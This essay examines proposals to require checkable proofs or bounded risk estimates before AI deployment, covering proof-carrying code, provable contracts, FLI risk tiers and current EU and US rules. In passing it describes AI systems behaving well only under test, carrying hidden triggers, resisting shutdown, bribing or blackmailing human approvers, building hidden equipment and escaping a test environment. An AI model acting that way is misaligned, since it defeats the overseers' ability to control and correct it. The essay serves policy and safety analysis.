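# Proposals to require proof of safety before AI is deployed, by law or in hardware

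## What it would mean to require a proof that an AI system is safe

A proof requirement would let a developer deploy an AI system only with an approved, checkable proof that the system meets stated safety properties. Its advocates, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, want it to apply to the most powerful AI systems. They propose enforcing it by law or through computer chips that run nothing without a valid proof, because they do not expect developers who are racing one another to take on the cost of such proofs voluntarily.

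The proposal has loose precedents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where a manufacturer must satisfy a regulator before a product enters service. Critics doubt that anyone can define "safe" precisely enough to prove it, or that proofs about large neural networks are possible at all. Others accept the aim but prefer other measures, such as a legal ceiling on risk, liability for harm, or a ban on the most dangerous systems. Much of the disagreement is about what such a proof covers, which is easiest to see in small programs, where the method already works.

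### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a given property. It requires an exact description of the system, an exact statement of the property, and a program to check the proof.

Suppose a program takes a whole number x and returns x² + x, and we want to show that the output is always even. Testing every 64-bit input at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years, because there are about 18 billion billion possible values. A two-line proof covers them all at once. The output equals x(x + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. Overflow doesn't change this, because a 64-bit machine that runs out of digits drops multiples of 2⁶⁴, which are also even.

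A proof written for a machine is a list of statements, each with a note of the rule and the earlier statements that justify it. The checker confirms that each rule yields the statement beside it and that the last statement is the property in question. This requires no insight, and the work grows roughly with the length of the list, though a proof with billions of steps still takes a while to check. Finding a proof can be much harder. If a prover faces ten possible moves at each of thirty steps, there are 10³⁰ sequences to choose from, while the checker has only thirty steps to confirm. Similarly, it is harder to find the two primes whose product is 8,051 than to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

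If the proof checker is sound, it does not matter whether a careful engineer or an untrusted AI system found the proof. People can rely on the checker, a small program they can inspect, however large the system that found the proof.

### Proof-carrying code

The computer scientist George Necula used this gap between finding a proof and checking one to design a way for a computer to accept programs from untrusted sources, which he described in *Proof-Carrying Code* in 1997. A digital signature would identify a program's author, but trusted people make mistakes, and some act maliciously. Necula wanted the computer's owner to have grounds for confidence in the code itself.

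The host first publishes a safety policy. It consists of rules that list the permitted operations and the conditions under which each is safe, and an interface that states what will be true when the program starts and what must be true when it ends. The producer writes the program, then runs a standard procedure that turns the program and the policy into a single logical formula, called the verification condition. If this formula is true, the program complies with the policy. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The host computes the verification condition itself from the code it receives, so the producer cannot substitute an easier formula, and checks that the attached proof proves it. If the check succeeds, the host can run the program any number of times without further safety checks.

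Necula's worked example is a short routine, hand-written in the processor's own instructions, that adds up the numbers in a list. In memory a list is either the value 0, meaning empty, or the address of a two-word cell, with the first word leading to an item and the second to the rest of the list. The danger is a read from a location that does not belong to the list. The policy therefore contains a rule which, in simplified form, runs:

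if r is a list, and r ≠ 0, then r and the word after it are safe to read.

Each read instruction adds to the verification condition a requirement that the address is safe to read. The routine tests whether r is 0 before it reads, so the prover can assume r ≠ 0, and the requirement then follows from the rule. Without that test, the proof would fail because nothing would rule out a read from an empty list. The loop also needs a statement that holds on every pass, which is that r is still a list and the running total is still an integer. The producer supplies this statement, and the proof has to show that each pass preserves it.

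Tampering with the code or the proof doesn't help an attacker. Most changes make the check fail, and if an altered pair still passes, the altered program also complies with the policy. The host's owner has to trust only the short checking algorithm and the soundness of the policy. Necula treated finding a proof as harder than checking it, and the producer does that harder work once, in advance.

The guarantee is also narrow, covering only the routine's use of memory and the type of its result. A faulty routine that returned 0 for every list would pass, because 0 is an integer and returning it involves no forbidden read. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the program will finish. It establishes only the property stated in the policy.

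### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a similar structure for AI systems. It uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects of the system are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier is a procedure that establishes, with a checkable certificate or a bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The approach allows for specifications and world models at graded levels of ambition.

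In symbols, the verifier establishes a statement of the form

P(system violates S, according to W) ≤ ε,

where S is the specification, W the world model and ε the largest probability of violation that society will tolerate. A full formal proof that the system never violates S, on any input, is the case ε = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues also admit weaker results. One is a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. Another is an estimate of such a limit that converges on the right answer as the verifier gets more computing time, which they would use where nobody can find a proof or formally define the behaviour in question. So the family is wider than "AI with a proof", and a law could demand the strong form or settle for a weaker one.

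Most of the difficulty comes from the condition "according to W", because the guarantee can fail where the world model W is wrong. Suppose a developer proves that a self-driving car braking from 20 metres per second always stops within 41 metres. The proof uses the usual formula for braking distance, v²/2μg, where μ measures the grip between tyre and road, and assumes that μ is at least 0.5. On ice μ may be 0.1, and the car needs about 204 metres. The proof contains no error, but the car can still hit an obstacle more than 41 metres away because the world model did not include ice. The developer could assume the worst and set μ at 0.1 everywhere. The guarantee would then hold on ice, but the car would have to keep a 204-metre gap even on dry summer roads.

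Dalrymple and colleagues try to close this gap with a definition that requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. But no proof inside a model can establish that the model fits the world, which remains a matter of evidence and judgement. Necula's guarantee was also relative to a model, since his theorem concerned an abstract description of one processor. Engineers had designed that processor to behave in a documented way, whereas nobody designed the surroundings of a general-purpose AI system, which include the people who talk to it.

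A specification that an AI system must never cause harm to a person needs formal definitions of "harm" and "cause". Theoretical proposals exist for both, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither term is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, and say that the acceptable level of risk should ideally be set through collective deliberation.

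### Tests, safety cases and proofs

Developers now rely mainly on testing before release, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If they succeed, they have shown that the model is unsafe, but if they fail, that is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A saboteur could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. And a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test, which more tests of the same kind cannot rule out.

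Testing can provide an estimate of a system's failure rate, but showing that the rate is very low takes a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles with no intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure, or about three billion for a rate of one in a billion. The estimate would also hold only while road conditions stayed the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

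Redundancy can lower the cost. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail at once only one time in a million. But independence is a strong assumption for two AI filters trained on similar data.

Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This history is a good argument for understanding what one builds, but a weaker one for formal proof, since engineers achieved the improvement without machine-checked proofs.

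A safety case is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include test results, proofs, expert opinion and details of how the developer will monitor the system. Human assessors decide whether it is persuasive. A safety case is more flexible than a proof because it can cover matters that nobody knows how to formalise, but it is also easier to get wrong because a weak step can go unnoticed in plausible prose. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the two as compatible, calling for safety cases with quantified guarantees based on empirical arguments, theoretical arguments or both. A proof would spare assessors from having to judge each step of the argument, but they would still have to judge the choice of specification and world model.

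### The standard, the check and the stop

Any rule about deployment has to settle what a developer must show, who checks it, and what stops a system that fails. In proof-carrying code, the host's owner writes the policy, the host's checker examines the proof, and the host does not load a program that fails. For AI, a legislature could settle each question separately. It could demand a formal proof and leave enforcement to fines after the event, or accept test results and have chips block any model without a certificate. It could also vary the standard with the danger, as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes with its tiers of risk.

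People debating these proposals often conflate the safety standard, the proof that a system meets it, and the means of stopping a system that doesn't. For example, attackers might break a chip's security, but this is an objection to one means of stopping a system and doesn't affect the value of proofs. The objection that nobody can define harm formally concerns the standard, and would apply just as much if courts did the enforcing. A government might also have real power to stop a release without any stated standard, which is close to what critics say of the United States in 2026.

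### What the law asks of frontier developers now

No known law requires a formal proof of safety before a developer deploys a general-purpose AI model. The main laws require testing, documentation and reports.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties for such models on those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this status. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories adopt a written safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time it goes on the European market. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

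California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The only federal measure is an executive order.

| Measure | What the developer must show | Who checks | What stops a model that fails |
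|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Results of evaluations and adversarial tests; assessment and reduction of systemic risks | The AI Office, within the European Commission | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | A public safety framework, and a public report when a new model comes out | Nobody before release; the state attorney general can sue over breaches | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with no bar on release |
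| New York, RAISE Act | A similar framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing compulsory; developers may offer early access | The National Security Agency decides which models count as covered | Nothing in the order itself |

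The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety case, since its signatories have to explain why they judge a model's remaining risks acceptable. Even under the code, a developer does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

The American arrangement is harder to describe because the government has kept its central document secret. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also directs them to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not state what officials should look for during the 30 days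 or what happens if they find it. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The legal scholar Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected within days that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent in edits. People briefed on the text told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it applies only to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. At a meeting with the companies on 4 August, officials said they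 would not publish the framework, people familiar with the discussion told Semafor.

They have kept to that. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September, and *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the plaintiff's account of the case. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. The records include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to the blog post *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

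Critics on both left and right call the arrangement "de facto licensing". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it to Semafor in early August as a "de facto licensing regime". Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, complained in an October article on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), that the public still did not know which models the framework covers. He makes the fuller argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of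 partners at the government's request, and it began a broad launch only after officials approved it in July. Conner infers that a government request is not really voluntary when the government has just pulled a competitor's product, though he allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The evidence supports part of this. The June episodes show that the government can halt or delay a release, but they predate the August framework, so they are not evidence of how it operates. Bot Mutiny reports from the official index that the records the government withheld include 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore still vetting who could use new models early some weeks after the framework took its final form, though this is only indirect evidence of how the framework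 operates. Nobody outside the process can tell whether officials could refuse a public release under it, or on what grounds. An American developer outside the briefings does not know what standard its model would have to meet, whereas a producer in Necula's scheme knows exactly what to prove because the host's policy is public.

New federal rules do not look close. President Trump's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October and agreed to commission a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability", among other subjects. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle advanced AI.

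## The case for requiring proofs by law and enforcing them in hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most demanding version of the proposal in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). They assume that such a system may be hostile or controlled by someone malicious. Training a model to behave well is little help once a hostile user has a copy and can retrain it, and careful conduct by the leading companies doesn't affect copies already in circulation. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on mathematics because even the most intelligent system can't prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible.

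### From neural network to verified program

Their plan has three steps. First, AI discovers algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks now do during training. AI then rewrites what it has learned as proof-carrying code. Finally, a global industry standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to run only code that carries a proof that it meets their specifications, which are stricter for more dangerous uses.

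The AI systems people use would therefore generally be verified programs rather than neural networks, a view Tegmark and Omohundro call controversial. They consider the insides of a language model too messy to verify. They attribute the success of neural networks to the way the networks learn. Training can improve a network through many small adjustments, whereas a search through all possible programs has no gradient to follow. Once training ends, the network is only one way to run the computation, and they expect a verified program that does the same job to run about as fast.

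In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described how he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then analysed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. They put the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers the network had never seen. Tegmark called this a toy example, and addition is an unusually favourable case because the right answer already has an exact definition. In a later talk with the same title, Tegmark reported that AI systems asked to produce formally verified code succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny but only 27% in Lean, a stricter and more general proof language.

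People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them spot omissions. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an existing checker that is only about 300 lines long.

McCluskey (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a review of the paper, identifies a problem with the third step. Training a neural network means running it many times before anyone has proved anything about it. If the best chips run only proven code, nobody can use them to train the networks that the first step needs. Developers might instead prove that nothing about the network can leak out of the training run except through the process that checks its safety. McCluskey doesn't rule out a future AI building something that secure. But developers then couldn't experiment with a rejected network to find out why its proof had failed, a drawback that he thinks the paper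 plays down.

### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the same control from programs to physical actions through "provable contracts". A provable contract is a formal rule, run on secure hardware, that permits an action only after checking a proof that the action complies. It generalises the "smart contract", a program on a blockchain that makes a payment when set conditions hold. A provable contract could govern a drone, a robot, a chip or a factory. The evidence it checks might be a full proof about software or just a cryptographic signature.

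People would need to amend these rules, but an attacker who could amend them could change a rule instead of breaking it. A provable meta-contract therefore restricts how anyone creates or changes other contracts. It might set out a voting procedure or require that contracts comply with local law. At the highest level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values. A voting procedure is easy to write as a formal rule, but there is no agreed list of basic human values to formalize.

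Courts enforce ordinary laws by punishing people who break them. Tegmark and Omohundro instead want devices to be physically unable to perform a forbidden act without a valid proof. In his talk, Tegmark contrasted this with "persuading some judge". The approach is most attractive for preventing harms that no later penalty could repair, and for stopping terrorists or AI systems that a fine would not deter. But a chip would enforce a badly drafted rule as written, whereas a judge can interpret the rule in light of its purpose or excuse a reasonable breach.

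The paper calls for a legal mandate on every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware, but a manufacturer could ignore it and sell ordinary chips. Even if engineers can build chips that physically enforce the requirement on users, enforcing the mandate on manufacturers would still depend on inspectors, courts and penalties.

Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Some of the rules they suggest are simple and don't need a formal definition of harm. AI software could be set to expire on a certain date or to run only in permitted places. Chips could need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so that a regulator could shut down a system by withholding them.

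### Proofs at every stage of an attack

To show how the parts fit together, Tegmark and Omohundro use a bioterrorism scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. A terrorist group uses an AGI to design a deadly virus and plan its manufacture. The group hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and put it into a protein shell, releases the virus over a city from AI-controlled drones, and spreads its message with social media bots. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof at each stage, and for each proof somebody would first have to write a definition.

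| Stage | What Tegmark and Omohundro would require | What people would first have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Factories sell no AI chips without provable safety checks | Which checks a chip must make |
| Running the AI | Data-centre chips run only programs with a safety certificate | Which programs are safe |
| Designing the virus | The design system produces only designs that are provably safe for humans | Which biological designs harm people |
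| Making the DNA | Synthesis machines do not operate without a proof of safety | Which DNA sequences are dangerous |
| Releasing the virus | Drones do not fly without a proof of safety | Which flights and payloads are dangerous |
| Spreading the message | Bots cannot manipulate media without proof that they are human | What counts as evidence of a human user |

The attackers have to get through every stage up to the release, so one working barrier is enough to stop them. The weak point is the right-hand column. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that nobody can formally define a dangerous DNA sequence. He wrote that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell.

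Omohundro replied in the discussion under Dickson's essay that he had something much simpler in mind. A synthesis machine would make only sequences that carried a digital signature from a governing body, which might keep a database of safe sequences or ask a committee to review new research. The proof would show that the machine can't operate without a valid signature. This is far more practical, but it guarantees less than a design that is "provably safe for humans", because the governing body could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake.

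### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro go further than recommending proofs. They argue that anything less leaves an opening for attack, and they rest this claim on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. His completeness theorem is distinct from his more famous incompleteness theorems. It concerns statements in first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematics. A "model" of a set of axioms is any structure in which all of the axioms are true. For axioms T and a statement φ, the theorem is:

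if φ is true in every model of T, then there is a proof of φ from T.

So if φ has no proof, it is false in at least one model of T. Suppose T describes a computer system and its surroundings, and φ is the statement that no forbidden event ever happens. If φ has no proof, then a forbidden event happens in some situation consistent with T. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have only finitely many states, and conclude that when a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

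For a single machine with a known design, this conclusion is correct and can be proved without Gödel. If the machine has N possible states and its design determines which states can follow which, we can list every state it can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. The list stops growing after at most N − 1 steps. If it contains a forbidden state, the path to that state is an attack. Otherwise, the complete list is a proof of safety.

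The list would be too long to write down, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. There may be a much shorter proof, as there was for Necula's list-adding routine, but the argument doesn't guarantee one. When a developer searches for a proof and fails, there may be an attack, or the system may be safe and the proof too long to find.

The appeal to finite machines also fits poorly with Gödel's theorem, which covers infinite models too. Suppose every guest in a full hotel changes rooms and no two end up sharing. A finite hotel must be full again, but an infinite one could have an empty room. A statement can therefore be true of everything finite and still have no proof. The mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that no proof system can capture exactly the statements that hold in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies this result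 to AI in *(AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proving that any procedure for certifying highly expressive AGI systems must sometimes be wrong, fail to certify some safe systems or take impractically long, even if it only has to handle finite hardware.

That rules out a universal safety certifier, but not proofs about particular systems. Omohundro gives much the same answer to people who raise the halting problem, a related result about what no program can decide. He says engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design their systems to be verifiable.

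Outside the computer, the argument depends on how well T describes the physical world. T may allow things that never happen. The car in the earlier example needs 41 metres to stop when the grip μ is 0.5, and 204 metres when it is 0.1. If T requires only that μ is at least 0.1, a gap of 50 metres cannot be proved safe, because in one model of T the road is icy. This is true even for a car that never leaves Singapore, where roads do not ice over. T may also leave out something real. Omohundro's own example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses the same memory cells repeatedly until neighbouring bits flip. The attack would still work if a proof was valid but treated memory as perfect ones and zeros.

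Omohundro thinks the physical side is manageable, because physicists already have laws that account for everything in ordinary experience and engineers have models grounded in them. A critic in the same discussion answered that nobody can work out from those laws how water freezes without repeatedly consulting measurements of real water. The critic seems right that a complete set of fundamental laws is of little use as the basis for a proof if nobody can derive the behaviour of a drone or a human body from it. Omohundro also concedes that engineers can't prevent physical failures in general, and can only bound their probability and limit the damage. Calling an outcome "impossible" for a physical device can therefore only mean that it is very unlikely if the model is right.

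Even if a violation exists, it may be impossible for anyone to find in practice. Suppose a computer unlocks for anyone who supplies a secret 128-bit key. The statement "nobody without the key can get in" can't be proved because it is false, since a stranger might guess the key. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and trying them all at a billion billion guesses a second would take about eleven trillion years. A clever attacker would look for a shortcut instead. Cryptographers usually rule out shortcuts by assuming that certain functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse, which nobody has proved. Omohundro acknowledges that cryptographers add this assumption to their axioms, and that anything proved from it loses its guarantee if the assumption is false. His scheme has the same risk wherever a provable contract relies on an ordinary digital signature.

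McCluskey concluded that this part of the paper "goes a bit too far". He would accept the argument if people demanded exactly the safety properties they needed and had unlimited computing power to search for proofs. But he thought they were much more likely to demand too much, so that a system could be safe without a proof, or too little, so that a system could be dangerous despite having one.

There is still a good reason to want proofs for systems that face capable attackers. An attacker looks for the one input that testers never tried, and a proof covers every input within the model. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anyone having written down the proof, but people would then have to rely on evidence that an adversary might manipulate. This argument doesn't show that a system without a proof is unsafe, or that proof is the only way to control AI.

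### The comparison with drug approval

Tegmark and Omohundro model the legal side of their proposal on the regulation of medicines. Before a company can market a new drug in the United States, it must satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug meets safety standards. The developer of a potentially harmful AI system would have the same burden. Society would agree on the standards, as it does for drugs, and chips would enforce them automatically. Tegmark and Omohundro expect companies to invest heavily in AI safety as a result, just as drug companies invest in clinical trials because the FDA requires them.

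Drug approval is a good precedent for making the seller show that a product is safe before release, but a poor one for requiring formal proof. A drug company tests its product on a sample of patients, and officials weigh the side effects they observe against the benefits. With automatic enforcement, people would have to do all of that weighing when they wrote the specification. Tegmark used the comparison to support a weaker rule. He said that AGI without "quantitative safety bounds at least" should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug with no figures for how many patients will suffer bad side effects.

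### The Future of Life Institute's risk tiers

The most explicit legal version of the proposal is *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. It sorts AI systems into five tiers. For the first four, the tier number is how many of three characteristics a system has to a high degree.

Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out multi-step tasks or complex actions in the world without significant human oversight, as a self-driving car does. Strong generality means that a system can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means that a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks.

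| Tier | Systems covered | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming with and without access to the system's internals |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | National authorities must approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |
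| 3 | Strong in all three | The national authority must approve a safety and security plan | National authorities must certify a formal verification of cybersecurity, controllability, a non-removable kill-switch and robustness to malicious use |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | A ban, until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is in Tier 1 because it outperforms any human at one narrow task but is neither general nor autonomous. The Institute put OpenAI's o3 model in Tier 2, as both general and expert. Tier 4 depends only on computing power. Its training limit is ten times the threshold in California's SB 53 and a hundred times the one in the EU's AI Act, but those laws impose duties above their thresholds, whereas Tier 4 bans training above its limit.

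A model's autonomy depends partly on how people use it. A company that gave o3 tools and let it work unsupervised on long tasks could move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3 without changing the model. Omohundro writes in *Regulating AGI*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, that every major AI laboratory was building agents in roughly this way in 2025. So under the Institute's definitions, the proof requirement would apply to general-purpose agents that companies already sell, and it is doubtful that any of them could meet it.

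The tiers avoid the problem that McCluskey found in the 2023 paper. A Tier 3 developer needs an approved plan before training but a proof only before deployment, so it can train and study an unproven network. However, no proof covers the training period, when a dangerous system might already be able to escape. The standards also leave enforcement to national authorities wherever people can use the system, and do not require chips to check anything.

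Some of the properties required of Tier 3 systems are harder to specify than others. A kill-switch could depend mainly on hardware. If chips stop when their tokens run out, engineers can try to prove that the chips will stop no matter what software is running. The Future of Life Institute also wants a proof that the system will never resist being turned off, which requires a formal definition of resistance. That definition might have to include persuading the operator to leave the system on. Robustness to malicious use is even harder to specify, because a student and a poisoner can ask the same chemistry question.

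### A gate between the AI system and the world

Omohundro's essay focuses more on checking what neural networks do than on replacing them. A provable contract would stand between an AI system and the software, machines or networks it acts on. The system would propose an action and attach a proof that the action follows the rules. The contract would carry out the action only if the proof is valid.

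Suppose an AI system manages a company's files, and the contract lets it delete a file only if the file is in a certain folder and another copy exists. To delete a file, the system must send the command with a proof that both conditions are met. The gate works the same way whether the system is a neural network or a verified program, and whatever its motives. Tegmark and Omohundro had already suggested in 2023 that even inscrutable systems could supply proofs for the actions they recommend. This approach doesn't require anyone to extract a readable program from a trillion-parameter model, but the model has to be good at writing proofs. Omohundro says this ability is only now appearing, and he expects AGI to be superhuman at it.

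The gate is also a response to the spread of open models. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro noted that a small Llama model could run on a $90 computer, outside any data centre that a regulator might watch. In the Windfall Trust essay, he accepts that people with untracked machines will run whatever models they like, but argues that harm generally comes from what a model does in the world, which gates can control. He prefers this to liability, which fails if nobody can trace the system that caused the harm. He also rejects human approval of each action, because people are too slow and an AI system could bribe or blackmail them. People would write the rules instead, and standards bodies could publish contracts for common purposes. Lawmakers would have to fit the arrangement into contract law.

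A gate can block only the actions that pass through it and break its rules. One commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program sending innocent-looking requests that together trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover all the software the program might contact. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment somewhere hidden, beyond all the gates. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". His final design requires every AI system to operate within a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that exists is the most dangerous.

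### What the advocates sought in 2026

Omohundro continued to promote the original programme, and a recording of his talk *Provable AI Safety* (2026) went online in February. Tegmark's public demands were broader. In September he told Fox News Digital that he wanted an "FDA for AI", as reported by Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. The following month he debated the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thinks Tegmark is too alarmed about AI. They disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment that summer was rogue AI or human error. But according to Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, they agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should have no more access than their work requires. A provable contract could express such a limit quite easily, and the 2023 paper lists limiting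 access among the problems for researchers to work on.

People who are not asking for mathematical proofs now make the drug comparison too. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Hinton said that a drug company does about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

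The Future of Life Institute's newest bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), also seems not to require proof. Published on 4 December, it would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that could enable cyberattacks or help to build biological weapons, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. The Institute's summary of the bill does not mention formal verification, which the Institute's standards of February 2025 had made the condition for deploying AGI.

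## The case for requiring a bounded risk instead of a full proof

A legislature could set a ceiling on the probability of major harm and accept any sound evidence that a system stays below it. That evidence could be a proof, test results, an analysis of how the system works, or a mixture of these. Dalrymple and colleagues lean towards this kind of rule. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they want developers to have to show with figures that a system is safe. Their co-author Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly said in a written statement for the US Senate that the onus should be on developers to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators.

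A risk ceiling appeals to lawmakers because partial evidence counts. Each piece of evidence can lower the estimated risk, and the developer passes once the total is low enough. Under a strict proof requirement, a developer who has proved most of what is required still fails.

### Setting the limit

Accidents differ in size, so one number isn't enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a "societal risk curve", which gives a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. The Netherlands has long used such a curve as a guideline for chemical plants and similar sites:

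F(N) ≤ 10⁻³ / N²,

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, for N of at least 10. An accident that kills ten or more should happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred or more at most once in ten million. Because of the square, the guideline treats one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total of deaths. Nobody designed it for global catastrophes. Extended to eight billion deaths, it would allow a yearly chance of less than one in 10²², which no evidence could establish.

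In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, then an acceptable chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In a podcast that December, he asked for a risk below one in 100 million a year, according to a summary by Shortform. The interview also cites estimates of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, including 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

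That multiple depends on whether the risk is measured in total or per year. A total risk of 10% is ten million times one in 100 million, well outside Russell's range. Spread over twenty years, though, it comes to about 0.5% a year, or 500,000 times the limit. A law would have to specify whether its ceiling applies to a year or to a system's whole life, and to one model or to the whole industry. If an industry-wide ceiling of one in 100 million a year were split equally among fifty models, each would be allowed a risk of one in five billion a year.

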